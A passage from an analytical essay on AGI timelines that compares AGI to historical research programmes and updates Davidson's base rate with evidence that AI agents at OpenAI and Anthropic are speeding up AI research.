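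This disagreement is mostly about adoption. AGI could arrive next year and still take decades to change the economy, so even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about electricity, we can't infer much from that about how long AGI will take to develop.

### Comparing the features

| Feature | AGI in 2026 | Most similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Natural example | The human brain | Flight, fusion |
| What is missing | Disputed | Fusion in the 1950s, cancer in 1971 |
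| Finish line | Approached by degrees, with no agreed test | Cancer |
| Time to test an idea | Hours for small models, months for the largest | Flight |
| Spending | Very large | Atomic bomb, moon landing |

The large technology companies now spend more on data centres and other equipment in a year than Apollo cost in total, after adjusting for inflation, though much of this equipment serves existing customers. Spending is the only feature in the table that AGI clearly shares with the bomb and the moon landing, the two cases people most often cite as examples of fast progress. Governments spent heavily on those two after the main science was in place.

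The comparison also depends on the start date chosen for AGI. The goal is 76 years old if it dates from 1950, when Alan Turing proposed a test for machine intelligence, and 70 if it dates from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Someone who counts only well-funded efforts might start in December 2015, when OpenAI was founded to build AGI, which makes the goal 11 years old.

The 2015 date is like starting the fusion clock with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, so 1956 is fairer if other programmes count from the first sustained effort. Choosing 2015 also helps an optimist less than it seems to. Six of the ten programmes were still unfinished after 11 years, and only the polio programme succeeded within the next forty. (The HIV and quantum programmes have not yet had that long.)

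### What "not yet" leaves out

Davidson imagines an isolated forecaster who hears only about the field's inputs and that AGI has not arrived. With Davidson's preferred settings, this forecaster would have put the chance of AGI in the following year at 1 in 364 at the end of 2020 and 1 in 370 at the end of 2026, a slight fall over the six years in which AI improved most. Whether AGI has arrived is also now in dispute, and Brockman and LeCun would have told the forecaster different things.

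Davidson meant his figures as a starting point, and they still make a large difference after updating on new evidence. His formula gives about a 3 percent chance of AGI in the next five years if *N* is 95, which matches the median of the ten cases, and about 1.3 percent if *N* is 300. Suppose the results of 2026 are ten times as likely if AGI is less than five years away as if it is further off. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds by ten and raises the chances to 23 and 12 percent. If the results are fifty times as likely, the chances are 60 and 40 percent.

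The factors of ten and fifty are only illustrations, but they show that a forecaster's interpretation of recent results now matters more than the choice between these two base rates. The base rate still matters somewhat, because someone who starts at 1 or 3 percent needs strong evidence to reach even odds. Fusion's long run of doublings shows that an impressive trend can be weaker evidence than it looks.

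### When AI does part of the research

People did the research in nearly all the past cases. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but only after the first one existed. AI researchers are using AI to work towards AGI, which they have not yet built, so the time past technologies took may no longer be a guide.

OpenAI says its agents now complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring model training, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run the models. OpenAI warns that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Its staff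 say people still came up with most of the key ideas behind its latest models.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's people or 30 percent of its computing power. If a team's output depended only on its headcount, the first answer would mean that agents raise output by about two-thirds. Agents probably speed up progress by less than that, because research also needs computing power.

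METR made a higher estimate for Anthropic after studying the company's internal data from August to October, concluding that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said they were working up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

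There are several reasons to doubt a large speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR acknowledges that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. OpenAI's version of a similar index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the whole field since late 2024. Mowshowitz, who thinks the acceleration is real, admits in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it is hard to see in public models alone.

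In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work because they favour tasks with clear answers. The gap seems large, since models can finish week-long tasks in METR's tests, yet OpenAI's agents fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in OpenAI's own tests. Naam also finds that from June to October, the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. But the agents now do better at four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did at two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so they are improving at real work too.

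Even a true doubling of research speed would not change the base rate much by itself. With *N* at 95, Davidson's formula gives a 7 percent chance of AGI in the next 12 years. If research went twice as fast throughout, those 12 years would produce as much work as 24 years at the old pace, and the chance would be 13 percent.

The result would be very different if the speed-up kept growing. If research ran at twice the old pace next year and the pace then doubled every year, four years would produce as much work as 30 years at the old pace. None of the ten cases shows whether such growth could last. METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about this. Models that cannot yet design a useful test of AI may also be bad at choosing the next research direction.

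### Early and late forecasts

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems take over AI research in 2027. Naam reports that in its recent updates the group still expects a rapid takeoff fairly soon. This forecast combines the comparisons with flight and the bomb, because growing inputs make AI good enough to do research and feedback then produces the takeoff. Mowshowitz thinks METR's results at Anthropic put AI several months ahead of the scenario.

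Other forecasts put AGI much later. In 2023, Newman compared AGI to cancer on Second Thoughts and expected it to take decades, which would leave researchers time to discover and solve problems that nobody had yet noticed. But he wrote this well before models could finish week-long tasks.

Part of the difference is that taking over AI research is a narrower goal than matching people at virtually every cognitive task.

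Wording alone can change such forecasts by decades. In a survey of 352 AI researchers that Yudkowsky cites, one group gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group was asked almost the same question, but about every occupation instead of every task, and gave a 50% chance within 121 years.
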